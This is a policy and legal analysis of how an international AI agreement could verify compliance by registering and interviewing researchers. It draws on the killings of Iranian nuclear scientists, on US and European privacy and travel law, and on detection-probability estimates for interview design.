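A remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle killed the Iranian physicist Masoud Alimohammadi in January 2010. That November, attackers killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Two gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten in July 2011 (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). In January 2012 a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, a department supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant. *Fourth Iranian Nuclear Scientist Killed in Car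 Blast* (Topychkanov, 2012) discusses his death as the fourth such killing.

Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six Iranian scientists killed before June 2025. That count probably includes Ardeshir Hassanpour, whose death in 2007 Iran blamed on a gas leak.

Israel had carried out its earlier killings secretly, but in June 2025 it published the names of its victims. The Israeli military listed 11 senior scientists. Other counts are higher:

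- Baghishov (2025), in *Names of nuclear scientists killed in Israeli attacks on Iran revealed*, lists 13 scientists whose funeral took place in Tehran on 28 June.
- Kurdistan24's *Iran Confirms Nuclear Scientist’s Death Days After Ceasefire* reached 15 from Iranian media reports.
- The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 people.
- The Telegraph, as Avaz relays it, gave a figure of more than 30 researchers.

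The 19 people the institute counted include the wife of one of the scientists, and an AI expert who may have died only because a bomb hit the building next door. The institute found no evidence linking the eight who are not on Israel's list to the weapons programme, though it had little information about them. Israel therefore meant to kill at least 11 scientists, and probably somewhat more.

The strikes also killed people who lived nearby. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat found that the strikes killed at least 71 civilians, including a two-month-old baby, according to The Jerusalem Post. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) includes an interview with a microbiologist who lived three floors below the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. The strike on Tehranchi killed the microbiologist's daughter, son-in-law and grandson. The family knew that Tehranchi was a physicist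 and ran a university, but not that he was important to the government.

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, the defence research organisation Fakhrizadeh founded. A strike in late March killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, who ran research at SPND. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *Before winding down the war*, report that Israel also appears to have led the killing of low-level figures. One victim, Mohammad Reza Kia, had almost no public trace beyond a few research papers and a doctoral course. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included laboratory staff and "the ranks that could replace them". Salem and Shalev give no total for the 2026 war, and the number of junior staff killed would be especially hard to establish.

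The killings removed witnesses as well as experts. Records of meetings in August and September 2003 quote Alimohammadi, Shahriari, Abbasi-Davani and Tehranchi discussing how to divide Iran's weapons work into open and secret parts. All four are now dead, so even an inspector with permission to ask what happened next could not interview them. WHMI, an American radio station, also reports a fear that nuclear expertise could spread if Iran's government became unstable. Western governments had the same worry about Soviet scientists in 1991.

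Iraqi academics remained in danger after the regime that had threatened them fell in 2003. Gunmen killed Muhammad al-Rawi, a doctor and the president of Baghdad University, that July. The BRussells Tribunal, a campaign group, has listed more than 300 murdered academics. Many taught subjects such as medicine or literature, so the list doesn't show how many weapons scientists died. The killers' motives probably included sectarian hatred, revenge on Baath Party members and ransom, and few cases led to a conviction. Some Iraqis accused Israel of a campaign against scientists, but nobody has proved it. A scientist deciding whether to talk to inspectors could reasonably worry about who would protect him if his government fell.

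### Whether UN bodies exposed Iran's scientists

In November 2011 Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote that the agency had made scientists into targets by naming them in a report that month. He reserved Iran's right to seek damages, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Kreider and Momtaz found that the report named only one scientist, Fakhrizadeh, whom the Security Council had named in its sanctions list more than four years earlier. Three of the four men killed between 2010 and 2012 were already dead when the report came out, so it can't have exposed them.

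After Ahmadi-Roshan's death, Iran's deputy UN ambassador said there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews to identify scientists, RFE/RL reported. That list included Abbasi-Davani but not Ahmadi-Roshan, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing*. The deputy ambassador also said that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met inspectors. An IAEA spokeswoman replied that the agency had not released his name and did not know him. Both statements could be true, since inspectors at Natanz might meet a supervisor without reporting his name to Vienna. The meeting was good reason to ask who knew about it, but it doesn't show that anyone passed his name to the killers.

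Iran repeated the charge in 2025. On 10 June, three days before Israel attacked, an Iranian intelligence source claimed that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later murdered (TASS, *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). Iran then published some of the documents. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the first batch. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described the material as mainly personal correspondence by Israel's envoy to the agency. Both outlets are Israeli, but Iran chose what to publish and had good reason to begin with its best evidence.

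In four formal letters of complaint during the war, which the agency circulated in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Mohammad Eslami accused its director general of inaction and complicity but not of leaking names. In July, however, an Iranian consul general said that IAEA staff had supplied the addresses of 16 dead scientists (Singh, 2025, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*).

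Israel had plenty of other sources for the names. The archive it stole in 2018 contained minutes of the 2003 meetings and a photograph of Tehranchi at a test of equipment for filming explosions. The United States publicly sanctioned him in 2019. Ten of the 11 scientists on Israel's list held known university posts, and Abbasi-Davani had run Iran's atomic energy organisation and stood for president.

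Addresses were harder to get. An Israeli commander told Frontline that Israel had mapped about 100 scientists, picked out the most valuable, and gathered intelligence on each one "up to the level of an apartment in Tehran". Neither the sanctions list nor the 2011 report could have supplied that detail. Iran hanged Vadi for helping Israel find his colleagues, in effect claiming that Israel had a source inside the nuclear programme.

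Israel therefore probably learned very little from the IAEA's published documents. There is no public evidence that inspectors passed on addresses, though outsiders can't rule out that one of them did. American intelligence had worked through UNSCOM in the 1990s, so Iran's suspicion was reasonable even if its specific accusations were poorly supported. A state that joins an AI agreement may have the same suspicion, and a promise of confidentiality won't be enough to reassure it.

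### Codes, crowds and safe houses

Coded identities protect only people an attacker hasn't already found. They would not have protected Tehranchi but might have helped someone as obscure as Kia. Many AI researchers' names are already public, but an attacker still has to find out which of them matter most. L'Orient Today reported that Israeli planners cut a list of 100 scientists to about a dozen. A register that matched names with duties would have made that choice easier. A verifier should store duties separately from names and let an inspector match them for only one person at a time.

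Restricting access to the register reduces the number of people who could leak it, but doesn't prove to the host state that nobody has leaked it. The verifier could record every search and add invented people to the register, with slightly different details in each office's copy. If one office's version turned up abroad, the verifier would know which office to investigate, but by then real names might have leaked too. National agencies can also lose such lists. Iran claims to have obtained the identities of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, but outsiders have not been able to verify this, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*.

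Interviewing many people makes it harder to tell who talked. If inspectors interview 200 people and one of them reveals a secret project, a government with no other information has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing who it was. But if only five knew about the project, the chance is 1 in 5, and a brutal government could punish all five. Harack and colleagues consider reducing each person's message to a single yes or no, which the verifier would combine with everyone else's before either side saw the result. They think a state could still defeat this by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families.

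Adding random errors would protect each person more, because nobody could be sure that a recorded "yes" was her real answer. Suppose a machine reverses each answer with a probability of 10%. If there is no violation, 200 people would produce about 20 yeses, give or take 4. If five people report a violation, the expected total is 24, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from chance. Holding the vote 20 times would increase the difference between the expected totals to 80 yeses, while the usual random variation would be only about 19. But all five people would have to take the risk 20 times, and the machine would have to keep only the totals, since anyone with a record of each person's answers could soon work out who had said yes.

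Relocation can protect a scientist's family as well as the scientist, but its record in Iran is mixed. A strike on a Tehran flat on 20 June 2025 killed a scientist and his wife and injured their daughter. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, cites a source who told the BBC that the flat was a safe house with guards inside. According to Avaz, after June 2025 Iran moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists and their families to safe houses in Tehran or the north, and people with no link to the nuclear programme took over their teaching.

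A scientist relocated for his protection looks like a recruit to a secret project, because he has stopped teaching and left his home. A verifier that monitors researchers would need the host state to report the move, but not the new address, and to bring him to a neutral place for interviews. His guards would still decide whom he could meet the rest of the time.

Asylum protects people from their own government but not from foreign assassins. Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary for a whistleblower and his family in a country allied with neither side. This would be safer than settling in the verifier's country and less alarming to the host state. It would work best for a whistleblower with few relatives to leave behind. The offer should not depend on what the whistleblower says, or he will have a reason to make up a violation.

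The parties could also promise not to attack or threaten anyone on the register, or offer rewards for harming them. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of those installations every January. Protecting only the people on the register would give governments a reason to declare their staff. But it might also make undeclared people seem like legitimate targets, including those a government had left off by mistake.

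The ban would not bind a country outside the agreement, and a member could kill someone and deny it. After Ahmadi-Roshan's death, the United States denied involvement, and an Israeli minister called Iran's accusations "completely baseless". The agreement would need to say who investigates a killing and what happens during the investigation. It could let a state stop supplying names for 90 days after an attack while inspectors continued to count its chips and visit its data centres, so that one murder would not end all verification.

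## What privacy and labour law allow in democracies

A government that wants to comply with an AI agreement may lack the legal power to make its citizens cooperate. In the United States, a treaty can't override the Constitution, a principle lawyers usually trace to the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *Reid v. Covert*. In American courts, the rights that limit the police would therefore also limit inspectors. In Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law would set the limits. No court has ruled on an agreement of this kind, so the best guide is how courts have treated similar powers.

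### How foreign inspectors get into American chemical plants

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. But a judge may grant one without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspectors chose the site under a neutral plan.

Congress used the same idea in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires officials to first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. The judge must promptly issue it if they show, among other things, that the plant has to report under the Act and that the inspectorate chose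 the plant by the agreed procedure.

In the United States, a challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects a violation, needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This makes the most important inspections the hardest to get. The requesting state may have evidence from spies that it does not want to show a judge.

Copying the Act would not be enough for an AI agreement. Unless the Convention requires it, an inspection may not extend to personnel data, research data, or the people entering and leaving the site, which an AI verifier would most want to examine. The warrant covers places, records and objects, but does not oblige anyone to answer questions. The Act prohibits wilfully impeding an inspection, but a court might well decide that an employee's silence is not obstruction.

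### A register of staff

A personnel register is the easiest of the three measures to make lawful. American employers already have to report each new hire's name, address and Social Security number to a state agency, generally within 20 days. The reports go into a national directory that officials use mainly to collect child support. Congress could require AI companies to report duties and places of work as well. A company that objected would probably be entitled to a neutral review before handing over its records, as the Supreme Court required for hotel guest registers in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

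It would be riskier to make individuals register themselves, as Scher proposes for high-risk researchers. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down orders requiring Communist Party members to register, because registering could expose them to prosecution. A state could require people doing permitted AI work to register, but probably couldn't punish someone for failing to register as a member of a banned project.

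American law would also restrict sharing the register with a foreign verifier. The Privacy Act of 1974 stops federal agencies from disclosing personal records without consent unless an exception applies, so Congress would probably have to authorise the transfer. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many foreign researchers at American companies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting employees' data. Consent is a poor basis, because an employee who could lose her job isn't free to refuse. A law that obliges companies to report the data is a much stronger basis, provided that it requires no more data than the agreement needs. Governments' own national security work falls outside the GDPR. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about telecoms companies, that EU privacy law applies when a government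 orders private firms to hand over data for national security. A register that governments compiled from AI companies' data would probably fall under EU privacy law for the same reason.

Sending the register outside the EU requires similar protection at the destination, or a specific exception. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because staff in China had access to European users' data without adequate protection. A treaty could supply binding safeguards, and the GDPR has an exception for important public interests. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would share any such data with the United States and China. In 2015 and 2020, the Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States because American intelligence agencies could access it. The court would probably scrutinise a treaty that deliberately gave those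 agencies the data just as closely.

### Making someone answer

An American can usually refuse to talk to an investigator who has no court order or subpoena. Even if the investigator has one, the Fifth Amendment lets people withhold answers that could help convict them. The government can override this privilege if it promises not to use the answers, or any evidence it finds through them, to prosecute the speaker. Similarly, the Supreme Court ruled in *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) that prosecutors couldn't use statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal.

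Giving a witness immunity can make it harder to convict them later. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran under a promise of immunity. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on what he had told Congress. A verifier that mainly wants to find a hidden project should usually accept this risk, since an engineer's truthful testimony is more useful to it than a conviction.

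The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination doesn't extend to companies, so a court can order them to produce records. It also doesn't cover a fear of prosecution abroad, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998). A Chinese researcher in California could not refuse to answer questions on the ground that his answers would get him prosecuted in China.

European law has a similar rule. British inspectors compelled Ernest Saunders, the former head of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that this use of his answers had made his trial unfair. On both sides of the Atlantic, a state can probably compel an interview to learn about a project if it does not use the answers to convict the interviewee.

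### Trade secrets, lawyers and union representatives

An engineer who answers a foreign inspector may break a confidentiality agreement, and in the United States she may also commit a crime. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes people who pass on trade secrets without authority, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A 2016 law protects people who report a suspected crime by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer, but it doesn't mention foreign inspectors.

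Export controls are a further obstacle. CSIS's *Foreign Students and Technology Transfer* lists "deemed" exports among the ways the United States limits outflows of technology. Under this rule, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Krige, a historian of science, writes that officials have enforced such controls more rigorously since 2001. Epstein, Link and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIV-8* (2022) discusses the book Krige wrote with the historian Mario Daniels. In it, Epstein notes that export controls cover even conversations between colleagues at academic conferences. An interview by a Chinese inspector about chip design could therefore need a licence.

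The law implementing an AI agreement would have to permit answers on the agreed subjects and override confidentiality agreements that forbid them. An engineer would still have to judge during an interview whether a question about training data was really about next year's product, and she would want a lawyer to help her do so.

Americans whom a federal agency compels to appear already have a right to bring a lawyer. The company's lawyer is the obvious choice, but she can report every answer to her employer, which makes her a kind of minder. An independent lawyer who owes confidentiality only to the interviewee would be safer. The same right could work very differently in China, where the justice ministry introduced an oath of loyalty to the Communist Party for new lawyers in 2012.

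Union representatives matter less in the United States, where few AI researchers belong to a union. Under *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975), a unionized employee can ask for a representative when her employer questions her and she reasonably fears discipline. This right doesn't apply to questions from an outside inspector, but it would apply if the company later questioned her about what she had said. In Germany, an elected works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, unless a law already requires the technology.

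### Lie detectors at work

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that staff take a lie detector test. An AI company that sent its staff to a treaty inspector's polygraph would probably break it. The Act exempts government employers, and it lets the federal government test some defence and intelligence contractors' staff for counterintelligence. That exemption might cover some staff at a company with a Pentagon contract, but checking treaty compliance isn't obviously counterintelligence.

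Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so it would probably rule out software that looks for nervousness in an engineer's voice during an interview at her office. It doesn't cover software that only compares the transcript with computer logs, because that software doesn't infer emotions. A verifier would lose little by accepting the ban, since people and machines are poor at spotting lies from behaviour.

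### Monitoring jobs and travel

The United States has restricted scientists' movements before. Harack and colleagues, citing Daniels, note that the Manhattan Project limited where its staff could live and travel and whom they could meet. *Controlling Knowledge, Controlling People* (Daniels 2019) links later travel restrictions on American scientists to the control of knowledge. Restricting travel can help control knowledge because scientists carry their expertise with them even when they take no documents.

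Ruth Shipley, who ran the State Department's Passport Division from 1928 to 1955, had great power over who could leave the United States. In 1952 the department refused a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who was known for his left-wing politics, so he missed a meeting in London about the structure of proteins. His work on proteins was not a military secret. The passport office's control over travel did not always rest on clear legal authority. According to *No Right to Leave the Nation* (2020), a muddle in Congress should in theory have made it legal to leave the country without a passport from June 1952 to January 1953, but nobody seems to have noticed.

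By the early Cold War, the government also stamped all passports invalid for travel behind the Iron Curtain, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do Americans Have a Right to Know About the World*.

The Supreme Court began to limit these powers in 1958. In *Kent v. Dulles* it recognised travel abroad as part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and held that Congress had not authorised the State Department to refuse people passports because of their beliefs. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) it struck down a law that made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Court found the law too broad because it ignored what members knew, how active they were, and where and why they wanted to travel.

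The Court was more willing to uphold restrictions on destinations. In 1965 it upheld a ban on travel to Cuba, although Rauh and Pollitt had argued in *Restrictions on the Right to Travel* that such restrictions were unconstitutional. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981) it also let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. Agee lost because of his own actions, whereas the law in *Aptheker* applied to everyone in a group.

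A ban on foreign travel by all machine-learning researchers would resemble the law struck down in *Aptheker*. Requiring people with access to frontier model weights to report trips in advance would be more likely to survive in court, and so would temporarily barring one person from travelling when they were about to take prohibited work abroad. The government would have to tell that person its reasons and let them respond. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon found the No Fly List's appeals process inadequate because it did neither.

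In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a man's right to leave the country. The man, named Bartik, had once worked with secrets at a state rocket design bureau, and Russia refused him a passport for years after he left that job. The court reasoned that he could pass on secrets without travelling, so keeping him in Russia did little to protect them. That argument is even stronger for an AI researcher, who could explain a training method in a video call.

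Inside the United States, the government can learn about job changes from payroll records and about foreign trips from border records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Most researchers who stop publishing have innocent reasons, so a gap in publications alone wouldn't justify a warrant. A private employer can monitor its staff more freely, but the Fourth Amendment can apply if the government orders the monitoring.

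Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including at work. A state may interfere only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than necessary. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his messages. They hadn't properly considered whether he knew about the monitoring in advance or whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. Asking employers to report absences of more than 30 days would be much easier to defend under Article 8 than recording everyone's movements.

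### People who already agree to monitoring

Many Americans accept close monitoring in return for sensitive work.

| Programme | Who takes part | What they accept | What refusal costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | About 4.2 million people in 2019 | Background investigation and continuing checks | Access to classified information, and often the job |
| Foreign-travel reporting | People with access to classified information or in sensitive posts | Advance approval of most private trips abroad, and reports of close foreign contacts | Possibly the clearance |
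| Human Reliability Program | Department of Energy staff and contractors in certain nuclear jobs | Medical and psychological evaluations, and random drug and alcohol tests | Those duties |
| Access rules for commercial reactors | Workers who enter protected areas without an escort | Background checks, psychological assessment, and random drug and alcohol tests | Unescorted access |

The US government has wide discretion over clearances because it owns the secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) it upheld background checks on scientists and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who worked for a university under a government contract. The Court stressed that the government has more freedom when it manages its own operations than when it regulates the public.

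A researcher at a private AI company counts as a member of the public here, because she has not asked the government for a job or for access to its secrets. If monitoring became a condition of doing any AI research, she would have to leave her profession to refuse it, and a court might doubt that she had really consented. The draft treaty goes further still by including interviews with former researchers, who would no longer get anything in return.

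People with security clearances give their information to their own government, whereas an AI register would go to foreign inspectors. Even the clearance system has been breached, and in 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

Research grants are an intermediate case. Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* describes checks on applicants' connections with foreign people and institutions. A scientist who objects can do without the money, and the checks don't cover company researchers who never apply for federal grants.

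The reactor rules are the most useful model because they apply to private employees. They depend on access to a dangerous place rather than knowledge of nuclear engineering, so an engineer who refuses monitoring can still teach or design pumps. An AI law could similarly monitor people with access to frontier model weights or very large chip clusters. It would miss research on a few chips, but it would be much easier to defend in court than one based on expertise.

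### Whether democracies would bind only themselves

One objection is that the law would constrain democracies more than their rivals. An American researcher could contest a subpoena for months, while the Chinese government would send a researcher the next day with rehearsed answers. China also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, but officials can approve them, so this law, like China's exit rules, protects the state's control more than it protects the researcher.

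This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a state that can order a witness to attend an interview may also be able to order them to lie. China also learns about the United States from newspapers, lawsuits and employees who change jobs freely, and doesn't provide the same openness in return. American negotiators might reasonably want more inspections of Chinese sites to make up for this.

States could still use exceptions for constitutional rights to cheat. The chemical weapons convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, yet the 1998 Act lets the US president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If China wrote the same exception into its law implementing an AI agreement, the United States would have weak grounds to object.

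The best reply to the fairness objection is to give both states the same narrow, published duties. The rules would define who must register by their access to models or chips, list the subjects of interviews, set time limits, and let people appeal to someone outside the agency that monitors them. Such rules would have a good chance of being upheld in American and European courts. They would also reduce abuse at home. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement creates some pathways for authoritarian risk, though they think it creates less of this risk than the current course does. Democracies face this danger too. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a State Department policy announced in May 2025 of excluding foreigners who study subjects such as misinformation and content moderation. A register of AI researchers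 would make it easier to single people out by field, so the law should forbid officials to use it for any purpose outside the agreement.

Publishing the rules would help a verifier interpret a refusal. If an American judge blocks an interview and publishes the reasons, the verifier can see whether the law required the refusal and ask for records instead. The verifier has better grounds for suspicion if officials refuse without citing any rule. Publication would not make the American and Chinese legal systems equal, because a Chinese court is unlikely to overrule the security services.

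## Designing interviews for an AI agreement

Four of the proposals for AI agreements provide for interviews, but none sets out a full procedure. They differ on whom inspectors would question, where, and about what.

| Proposal | Interviewees | Place | Subject | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Key personnel at AI developers | The developer's site, during an inspection | Staff's security concerns, with room to follow up | None specified |
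| Scher and Thiergart | People working on AI development | Neutral places | Compliance with the treaty | Guarantees of privacy and safety |
| Baker and colleagues | Employees likely to know of a violation | A building the verifier secures | Narrow questions agreed in advance | Private visits of equal length |
| Article IX of the draft treaty for a halt | People who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent fields | Not specified | Banned research | The home state may oversee the interview |

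The proposals differ partly because they have different aims. Wasil and colleagues envision inspectors visiting a known company to conduct interviews and review its code and safety measures. The draft treaty bans some research, so its inspectors would also need to question people who have left the field.

### Choosing the interviewees

The verifier should choose the interviewees, because the host state could pick people who know nothing. The verifier could draw names at random from the personnel register to avoid revealing whom it suspects. It could also pick people by role, or ask for individuals by name based on its own records. Asking by name makes the best use of intelligence but may expose the source.

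Mixing random and targeted selection would hide why each person was chosen. Of 40 interviewees, the verifier might draw 20 at random, choose ten by role and ten by name, and hand over a single alphabetical list. The host state may want proof that the draw was fair, but the proof would show which 20 people were not drawn at random. A limit on how often inspectors can call the same person for interview would protect people from harassment without revealing how they were chosen.

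The right roles to interview depend on the suspected violation. Baker and colleagues list who would probably know about each kind of violation. A hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and procurement staff. If a company has misdescribed a declared training run, the engineers who worked on it are better witnesses.

A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring equipment would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. If each researcher took four inspector-days, seven or eight inspectors could interview 400 of them in a year. Interviewing everyone at the largest suppliers would be far harder, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around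 100,000 employees.

### What random interviews would catch

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom know of a violation, and the verifier interviews 40 people at random. The chance that at least one of the 40 knows is about

1 − (1 − 50/1,000)^40 ≈ 87%.

That person also has to reveal the violation, either on purpose or by a slip. If each person who knows does so 5% of the time, the chance that a round of interviews detects the violation is only

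1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)^40 ≈ 10%.

Four independent rounds would raise this to about 33%. Rounds every three months would raise it to about 80% after four years, but a secret AI project might finish long before then.

The 5% figure is a guess, and doubling it would raise the chance of detection to about 18% a round, as much as doubling the number of interviews would. A safer building might therefore be a better use of money than more inspectors. Interviewing all 1,000 people once would have about a 92% chance of detecting the violation and would occupy about 18 inspectors for a year.

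These figures are probably too high, because they assume that people decide independently whether to talk. Somebody who lied well in January will probably lie well in April. If the host state has threatened everyone, all 50 may stay silent. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that everybody who knows would talk and a 95% chance that nobody would, so more interviews could not raise the chance of detecting the violation above 5%.

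The host state can also take the people who know off the list. If it removes all 50, random interviews will never find one. If it removes 40 and leaves 10 because they have to keep working on declared machines, the chance of detection falls to about 2% a round, or 8% over four rounds.

The verifier can recover some of this loss with its own list. Suppose it has found 100 people who should be on the register but aren't, and ten of them know of the violation. Interviewing 20 of the 100 at random would give about a 10% chance of detecting it, the same chance as 40 random interviews from a complete register. But the host state would first have to make these people available for interview, and it might claim that they had retired or never existed.

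### Whether a state would produce its real witnesses

Harack and colleagues object that a host state will hide or select its witnesses when the stakes are high. If so, interviews would work best in low-stakes cases, which are also where they matter least.

Baker and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of impostors and missing staff. Inspectors can look up a person's publications and social media, check whether a team is about the normal size for its work, and test whether somebody has the knowledge their job requires. For example, a person who claims to schedule jobs on a chip cluster should be able to explain what happens when a machine fails overnight. Impostors, or colleagues of missing staff, could also tell the inspectors about the deception.

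But hiding witnesses makes the violation harder to carry out. Because inspectors compare access logs with the register, the host state would have to give the 50 people a separate workplace with its own chips, and then explain where those chips went. Interviews can therefore make cheating slower and more expensive even if no witness confesses.

This reply is weak against a state that already has undeclared chips and a loyal team. Interviews with its declared staff might reveal only that some colleagues had left without saying where they were going. Harack and colleagues are right that an agreement shouldn't depend on interviews alone in that case.

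### Notice and place

Two weeks' notice gives interviewees time to find a lawyer, but it also gives the host state time to coach them. A day's notice leaves little time for either. The agreement could fix the dates of each round months ahead and have the verifier name the interviewees only the evening before, with independent lawyers already on call. The host state would then have to coach everyone who might be called.

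Interviews at the workplace are convenient, and an engineer can point to the machine she is describing. But her colleagues can see her go in, and her employer may have cameras or microphones in the room. Baker and colleagues propose using a building near the employer's offices that the verifier physically secures. They think ordinary encrypted messages would not be enough, because a government could film the employee or tamper with her computer. All visits would last the same amount of time to avoid singling anyone out.

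Scher and Thiergart call for interviews in neutral places. The secured building might qualify if both sides had inspected it, but the interviewee would still go home to where her government could arrest her. A third country would be safer, but interviews abroad create problems with families, passports and job offers. The building seems better for routine interviews. Anyone who asks could be interviewed abroad, though asking might itself attract suspicion.

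### Does Article IX bring back the minder?

The draft treaty lets the researcher's home state oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct". It doesn't define oversight, so a state minder could sit beside the researcher and listen to every answer without violating the treaty.

Having an official from the researcher's own government in the room does have a legitimate purpose. The interviewers would come from the United States and China, and a Chinese researcher could otherwise find himself alone with an American official who wanted to recruit him. But removing his government's official wouldn't make the interview private, because under the draft, reports of what inspectors learn go to an Executive Council on which both countries sit. The draft asks for sensitive information to stay confidential as far as possible, but a researcher's own government might still recognise him from the details.

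The parties could guard against misconduct in several other ways:

- **An official behind soundproof glass** could see threats or the handing over of documents. He could also see how long the researcher talked and whether she was upset.
- **A neutral observer** from a third country could listen to everything and report only misconduct. Both governments would have to trust the observer's discretion.
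- **The interviewee's own lawyer** could stop improper questions, provided that the lawyer did not also work for the employer or the state.
- **Questioning staff afterwards** would let the host state learn whether inspectors had kept to the agreed subjects. Baker and colleagues suggest a check of this kind, but it gives the host state an excuse to interrogate every witness.

A neutral observer and an independent lawyer would protect the researcher best. Each interviewee could also fill in a short form about the inspectors' behaviour, with no space to describe the questions or answers. Article IX should define oversight as these measures and bar home state officials from hearing the interview.

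### Recording and the Méndez Principles

The *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) offer a standard for the inspectors' own conduct. They are usually known as the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, who called for such a standard as the UN's special rapporteur on torture. They were written with questioning by police and other officials in mind. They reject coercion because it is wrong and because it produces unreliable information, and they recommend building rapport, asking open questions, respecting legal safeguards and training interviewers.

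An inspector who followed the Principles would begin by explaining the purpose of the interview, who would see the answers, and the researcher's right to have a lawyer and to decline questions. She would then ask for a free account, such as what the researcher had worked on since January, before asking about particular dates and machines. But the Principles can restrain only the inspectors, and the greatest pressure on a researcher may come from his own government.

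They also favour a full recording, ideally audio or video. This protects interviewees from abuse and would prevent many of the disputes over translation that UNSCOM had. But if the host state obtained the recording, the interview would no longer be private. Written notes are less dangerous but less accurate.

One compromise is to encrypt the recording so that opening it requires two keys, one held by a neutral body and the other by the interviewee's lawyer. They would open it only to settle a complaint. Another is to record only the inspectors' voices, which would show whether they asked forbidden questions. But a follow-up question often reveals the previous answer. If an inspector asks, "Which building was that in?", the host state can guess what she has just heard. The two-key recording is probably better, though some researchers will reasonably refuse any recording. In those cases, inspectors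 should take notes.

### Questions that leave out the method

Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow, agreed list. Wasil and colleagues prefer semi-structured interviews, in which inspectors prepare questions but can pursue an unexpected answer. The parties could combine these approaches by agreeing on the subjects and allowing follow-up questions only about who, when, where and which machines. Inspectors could not ask how a model works, how the company trained it or what data the company used.

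| Subject | Sample question | What inspectors can compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Which chip clusters did you use last month, and for roughly how many days? | Job and power records |
| Compute use | When was a cluster last unavailable to your team, and what reason did you get? | Maintenance records and the answers of data-centre staff |
| Unreported training runs | When did the longest job you worked on since the last declaration start and end? | The declared list of runs |
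| Unreported training runs | Has anyone asked you to rename a job, split it up or move it to another cluster? | Account logs and an interview with that person |
| Reassigned staff | Who has left your team since January, and where do they work now? | The register and the new employer |
| Reassigned staff | Do you still work with anyone who has officially left the team? | Building access logs and code records |

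Even these answers can be commercially valuable. A rival who learned how long a company's largest job ran might work out when its next model would appear. Inspectors could accept ranges, such as "more than 1,000 chips", when they don't need an exact figure.

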